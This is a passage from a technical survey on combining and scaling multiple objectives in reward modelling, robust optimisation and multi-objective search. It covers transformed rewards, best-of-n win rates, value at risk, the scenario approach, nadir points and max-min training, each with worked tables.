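|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
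| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two answers have the same raw sum because the unbalanced one's high score on the second objective makes up for its low score on the first. The balanced answer has the higher transformed sum.

Unlike a percentile rank, this method keeps the Bradley-Terry unit, so doubling all the rewards would make the transformed reward level off more sharply but leave every rank unchanged. The method also limits only how high the transformed reward can go. A very bad answer can still get an arbitrarily low reward, whereas a rank can't fall below 0.

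Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if a separate reward model scored it above the reference policy's median answer on both objectives. Adding transformed rewards gave more successes than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in RLHF and in best-of-n with up to 191 answers. The advantage appeared even when the trained model stayed close to the reference policy and could do little to exploit errors in the reward model, so they attribute it mainly to how their method combines objectives. With more training, the model trained on raw rewards exploited such errors and the gap widened. However, the measure of success favoured their method, because the transformed sum also rewards answers that do well on both objectives.

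In tests on helpfulness alone, centring the reward without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference point of 0 did worse than raw rewards. The choice of percentile therefore matters, and with several objectives it also replaces weights. A lower reference point makes an objective's transformed reward level off sooner, which gives the other objectives more influence. In RLHF, Wang and colleagues raised the reference point for helpfulness to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum of raw rewards had also favoured helpfulness.

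### Judging best-of-n by win rate or expected reward

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, but how good it is depends on how we measure success. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) judged it by the expected true reward and found that more complicated methods could do better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged it by the true win rate against the reference policy and reached a more favourable conclusion.

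Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two reference answers is better. A tie under only one of them counts as half a disagreement. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as under the reference policy, so these errors can reduce the win rate by at most about nε. But if n is too small, the sample may not contain an answer as good as those of the policy we want to match. They prove that with the right n, best-of-n balances these two losses almost as well as any method that only samples from the reference policy and scores the answers.

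If n is too large, the reward model's errors can still largely determine which answer is picked. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a sample-based quantilizer, which draws many answers and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. However many answers we draw, no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it is in a single draw. The method still requires choosing M.

Win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. Suppose one reference answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that lowers its utility by 10,000 units, and the reward model mistakenly ranks all such answers above the rest. Its other rankings are correct, so it ranks only 0.2% of pairs differently from the true reward.

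| Method | Chance of a dangerous answer | True win rate | Expected loss from dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 90.0% | 100 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 89.6% | 952 |

The win rates are almost the same, but best-of-100 causes nearly ten times as much harm. Sriraman and Block prove more generally that the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large even if the reward model disagrees with the true reward on an arbitrarily small share of pairs. Win rate also can't rise much near the top, since going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point however much better the answers become.

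Expected reward counts the size of each gain and loss, but it requires a unit that comparisons may not supply. When people only say which of two answers is better, Sriraman and Block doubt that there is a true numerical reward beyond the order of the answers. Two reward functions with the same order lead best-of-n to the same choices, but its expected reward, and whether another method would do better, can depend on which function is used.

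When rewards are pass-or-fail, raising one of the two measures always raises the other, because the win rate is ½ + (s − p)/2, where s is the share of the policy's answers that pass and p is the share of the reference policy's answers that pass.

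## Samples and percentiles in robust and multi-objective optimization

Percentile spreads and percentile ranks compare actions by taking percentiles of their expected utilities. Robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work well when the circumstances are uncertain, also uses percentiles, but it usually takes them over a single action's utilities in the possible states of the world.

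Extra copies of action O can therefore change an objective's percentile spread, but not any action's own percentile over states, which depends on how likely each state is. That percentile is still in the objective's original unit, so anyone who adds several robust objectives has to scale them like any others.

### The percentile criterion

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions. In each state, the agent's action determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. People usually estimate these probabilities from limited data, so a policy can perform much worse than they expected. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria for choosing a policy under this uncertainty. The best-known form is

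maximize y, subject to P(expected return of the policy ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is over models, which are the possible values of the unknown parameters. If α is 0, the policy has to reach y even under the worst model. If α is 0.05, the agent can disregard the worst 5% of models, so a single very unlikely model can't determine the policy. In finance, y is called the value at risk.

The criterion is hard to compute because different policies do badly under different models. Suppose there are 20 equally likely models and α is 0.05, so the criterion excludes each policy's worst model. One policy has a return of 0 under model 1, another has a return of 0 under model 2, and both have a return of 10 under every other model. Both score 10. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected return of 5 under models 1 and 2. The criterion excludes only one of these models, so the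 agent scores 5.

A mixture of two good policies can thus be worse than either, and a method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck before it reaches the best one. Delage and Mannor solved some forms of the problem efficiently but found others "highly intractable". *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

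The usual workaround is to pick the policy with the best worst-case value over an ambiguity set, a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee is valid but often too pessimistic. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, an action has two outcomes worth 0.25 and one worth −1, and the bad outcome has an estimated probability of about 5%. With α at 0.2, the value at risk is about 0.15 (they give 0.17). But a standard ambiguity set includes a model in which the bad outcome has a probability of 18%, which makes the action worth only 0.025.

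These sets can also grow with the number of states. Lobo and colleagues avoid building one. Their algorithm repeatedly updates the value of each state, as ordinary planning methods do, but scores each action by a percentile of its value over sampled models instead of the average. The result is still only a lower bound on the true criterion, but they prove it is a tighter one.

### Averaging the outcomes beyond the percentile

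The percentile criterion takes no account of how bad the disregarded models are. Conditional value at risk does, because it averages the outcomes in the worst share α. For a return X, it equals

the maximum over t of: t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α

The best t is the value at risk, so the formula takes that percentile and subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely models and α is 0.05.

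| Policy | Return under 96 models | Return under the other 4 | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Dangerous | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | −798 |

Conditional value at risk also treats mixtures more sensibly, because a mixture never scores below the average of its parts. This often makes the measure easier to optimize. In the example with 20 models, it is 0 for each of the two policies and 5 for the coin toss between them.

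Conditional value at risk depends more on numerical utilities than value at risk does. Cubing every model's return preserves the order of the returns, so it would not change which policy has the highest value at risk, but it could change which has the highest conditional value at risk. Sampling can also easily miss rare disasters. A random sample of 20 models would contain none of the Dangerous policy's four disasters 44% of the time, and the Dangerous policy would then look as good as the Safe one.

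Both measures can describe uncertainty about the model or randomness within a known model. Lobo and colleagues note that most work on conditional value at risk in reinforcement learning deals with randomness within a known model, so its guarantees don't cover errors in the estimated probabilities.

### The scenario approach

Engineers often look for the cheapest design that satisfies a constraint with high probability, such as a power grid that meets demand in 95% of conditions. Geng and Xie (2019) describe two obstacles in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*. Calculating the probability of violating the constraint can require an integral over many uncertain quantities. The set of acceptable designs is also often non-convex, so a blend of two acceptable designs can be unacceptable.

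The scenario approach replaces "in nearly every case" with "in every sampled case". The designer draws N scenarios at random and finds the cheapest design that satisfies the constraint in all of them. If the constraint is convex in each scenario, so is the sampled problem, and standard software can solve it. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, give a sufficient sample size:

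N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the acceptable probability of a violation, d is the number of decision variables, and β is the acceptable chance that an unlucky sample produces a design that violates the constraint with probability above ε. If ε is 0.05, β is 10⁻⁶ and d is 10, the formula gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios.

| ε | β | d | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 953 |
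| 0.05 | 10⁻¹² | 10 | 1,506 |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 4,553 |
| 0.005 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 9,527 |

The number of samples required rises slowly as the required confidence increases, but quickly as the allowed violation rate falls. It does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities or the shape of their distribution.

Testing one design chosen in advance would take only 270 scenarios, because a design that fails more than 5% of the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. The scenario approach needs more because it uses the sample to choose the design, so the chosen design can happen to fit those particular scenarios. More decision variables allow more ways to fit the sample.

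Very small violation rates can make the sampled problem too large to solve. Choi and colleagues calculate that a 0.1% violation rate requires 7,992 scenarios at 95% confidence, even with one decision variable. They propose sampling fewer scenarios but tightening the constraint in each. If the uncertain quantities are normally distributed, dividing the constraint's limit by 1.2 reduces the number to 969. In a test with a violation rate of 0.001%, the solver found no solution to the ordinary version within an hour, but solved the tightened one in about 65 seconds. The tightened designs cost more and violated the constraint less often than required. The proof covers only the limit as the violation rate approaches zero, and the method relies on knowing how quickly the tails of the uncertain quantities' distribution shrink.

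Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, handle power-law tails by sampling only from a region that contains all the dangerous scenarios. In an example with 15 variables and a violation rate of 0.1%, they need 2,000 scenarios instead of more than 200,000, but the larger number comes from an older formula, and the formula above gives about 53,000. Their method requires the designer to identify the region and sample from it.

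### What the scenario guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits how often violations happen, not how bad they are. A bridge that sways slightly too much and a bridge that collapses each count as one violation. The constraints need no common unit, because measuring one in millimetres instead of metres doesn't change which scenarios violate it. But a designer who wants to limit the total size of the violations does need a common unit, and has to decide how many millimetres of sway are as bad as a degree of overheating.

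The guarantee also depends on real cases coming from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If some cases are up to K times as likely in reality as in the sampling distribution, the true violation rate can be as high as Kε. With ε = 0.05 and K = 10, violations could occur half of the time. If some real cases could never have been sampled, the guarantee puts no limit on the violation rate.

Designers can instead require the constraint to hold with high probability under every distribution in some set. Geng and Xie call this an ambiguous chance constraint and note that it is generally harder to solve. Designers also have to choose the set, just as they have to choose a reference distribution for scaling.

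### Ideal and nadir points

Multi-objective optimization looks for efficient solutions, the ones on the Pareto frontier. The ideal point lists each objective's best value on the frontier, and the nadir point lists its worst. Engineers often scale each objective by the gap between its two values, as Gonczarowski and Segev do for utilities. Since engineers typically minimize objectives, the ideal value becomes 0 and the nadir value becomes 1.

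The nadir point is harder to find than the ideal point because it depends on which solutions are efficient. Simply looking for the worst value of an objective would turn up useless solutions that are bad at everything. With two objectives there is a shortcut, because the best efficient solution for one objective is also the worst efficient solution for the other. The shortcut can fail with three. In this example, higher values are better:

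| Solution | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for objective 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Best for objective 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Best for objective 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Compromise | 0 | 9 | 9 |

All four solutions are efficient. Using only the first three gives an estimate of 5 for the nadir value of objective 1, but including the compromise lowers it to 0.

Evolutionary optimizers estimate both points as they search. In *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, Tanabe compared three ways of estimating them in optimizers that search near a user's target. The first uses only the current candidates, the second also uses the best value found so far, and the third keeps an archive of efficient solutions at the extremes.

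The archive usually gave a good ideal point but often the worst nadir point, because it kept poor solutions from early in the search. The optimizer rarely explored the ends of the frontier, so it found nothing to replace them. Using only the current candidates often gave the worst ideal point but usually the best estimate of the objectives' relative ranges, which are all that matter for a weighted sum.

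None of the three scaling methods was clearly best overall. For one of the optimizers, R-NSGA-II, all three were better than no scaling when each objective's values were ten times as large as the previous one's. When the scales were nearly equal, leaving the objectives unscaled was usually best.

Mogami and Tanabe's 2026 experiments show how a poor estimate can misdirect the search. They ran R-NSGA-II 31 times on each of four standard problems with two equally scaled objectives. The table shows the average error in covering the target region.

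| Problem | Without scaling | With estimated scaling |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ1 | 0.0052 | 0.0189 |
| DTLZ2 | 0.0085 | 0.0919 |
| DTLZ3 | 0.0127 | 0.0905 |
| DTLZ4 | 0.0598 | 0.0454 |

On DTLZ2, the candidates were spread widely at first, so the estimated scale was reasonable. As they gathered on one part of the frontier, the estimated ideal and nadir points shifted toward that part too. This distorted the scaled distances, so a distant solution appeared closest to the target. The optimizer then searched around that solution, which made the estimates worse.

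Scaling can also change which solutions a user's target selects. Mogami and Tanabe give an example in which the efficient solutions run from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0) and the target is (0.4, 6). The closest efficient solution is (0, 5) in the original units but (0.15, 3.5) after exact scaling. Some published methods measure distance in the original units and others measure it after scaling, so a user can pick an optimizer that searches the wrong region. Defining the region by dominance, for example as all efficient solutions at least as good as the target on every objective, avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the values.

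### Which objective is worst off

Max-min training improves whichever objective is lowest, instead of a weighted sum. It can protect a minority's preferences or stop a model from neglecting a difficult goal. But the objectives can only be compared on a common scale, and the scale's zero point matters as well as its unit, unlike in a weighted sum. Actions P and Q from the running example show this. P is worth 80 under objective A and 40 under objective B, and Q is worth 70 under A and 60 under B.

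| Change to objective B | Lower value for P | Lower value for Q | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, under B | 60, under B | Q |
| Multiply by 2 | 80, under both | 70, under A | P |
| Add 40 | 80, under both | 70, under A | P |

Both changes are positive affine transformations, so B's preferences are the same in every row.

A large unit can reduce an objective's influence in a weighted sum but increase it under max-min. When range scaling divides B by 10,000, B barely affects the weighted sum, and P wins. Under max-min, the same division puts every ordinary action close to 0 under B, so B is nearly always the worst-off objective. B therefore decides between P and Q, and Q wins.

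One response is to score all the objectives on the same fixed scale. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate replies from 0 to 1 for task progress and for emotional quality. They sampled eight replies for each turn of a conversation and trained a model to prefer the reply with the highest minimum score to the one with the lowest. In emotional-support conversations, the trained model's average minimum score was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to imitate human replies. In price negotiations, it was 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the original model.

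The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. The two scores also aren't necessarily comparable just because they have the same limits. If the judge rates emotional quality more harshly, that objective will have the lower score more often, even if the replies are no worse in that respect.

Tu and colleagues describe the sum and the minimum as two ends of a family of averages. The geometric mean, √(ab), lies between them and is the only one whose best option stays the same when the objectives' units change. Like the Nash bargaining solution, which also multiplies the objectives, it still needs a meaningful zero point.

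### Range, reference and batch scales in training

Suppose two rewards, X and Y, are pass-or-fail. The reference policy passes X 50% of the time and Y 5% of the time, and the trained model passes X 60% of the time and Y 20% of the time.

| Scale | X | Y | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, with fail as 0 and pass as 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Y |
| Reference standard deviations above the reference mean | 0.20 | 0.69 | X |
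| Win rate against the reference policy | 0.55 | 0.575 | X |
| Batch standard deviations above the batch mean | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Range scaling compares the rewards' current levels, while the two reference-based scales compare how much the rewards have improved. The last row takes its statistics from the model's current answers, which causes a problem for max-min training. Subtracting the batch mean makes every objective average zero, so those averages don't show which objective is furthest behind. MO-GRPO and GDPO avoid this problem because they use such statistics in weighted sums.

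Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every possible answer, max-min training largely ignores the rest. They prevent this by replacing each reward r with

r − β ln E[e^(r/β)]

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the average is over the reference policy's answers. The subtracted term is λ ln Z from QRPO with β in place of λ, so the new reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer becomes under the best policy for that reward alone. No policy can make every answer more likely than another policy does, so no reward can now be below another for every answer. This fixes the zero point but not the unit, because doubling a reward still doubles the gaps between answers.

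Their method, MPO, trains a separate model for each reward, then combines the models' output probabilities using the weights that solve the max-min problem. They compared it with max-min reinforcement learning, which used variance scaling, and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the separate models. The objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers against the reference model's, and the table shows each method's lowest win rate on the three objectives.

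| KL penalty weight | Reward Soups | Max-min with variance scaling | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.8% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% |

MPO did best in both cases, but the methods differ in much more than their scales, so the results don't show that its scaling was responsible. With the weaker penalty, even MPO lost to the reference model on helpfulness more often than it won.

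Xu and colleagues prefer frozen reference statistics because rewards change quickly early in training, so updates based on current statistics can oscillate. But other experiments support scaling within a batch for weighted sums. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes a system that steers a language model towards harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty while it writes. The rewards' typical standard deviations were 0.0050, 0.0035 and 0.0008, so with equal weights and no scaling, honesty should get only about 9% of the influence instead of a third. In a test with 60 prompts and seven settings, removing the scaling hurt honesty most. The rank correlation between the requested weights and the results fell from an already weak 0.21 to −0.01. However, removing the scaling also put the rewards out of proportion with another term in the system's selection score, by a factor of about 500, which could by itself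 have made the weights ineffective.

The most direct comparison of two scales comes from Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They train one model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts the mix of weights towards those that the model currently serves worst. The adversary judges each answer by a smoothed percentile rank among the answers in its batch:

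smoothed rank of answer j = average over the other answers k of σ(rⱼ − rₖ)

These ranks always average ½ for each objective, so they can't show that the model is doing badly on one objective overall. They can still show that the answers written for certain weights rank low.

Replacing the smoothed ranks with range scaling barely changed the trade-offs the model could reach, on two pairs of objectives with five training runs each. Making the ranks sharper or smoother also made little difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ranks are useful mainly because they don't require knowing each reward's range in advance. However, the scale affected only the adversary's choice of weights. The model always trained on the raw rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods would compare if they scaled the model's training rewards.
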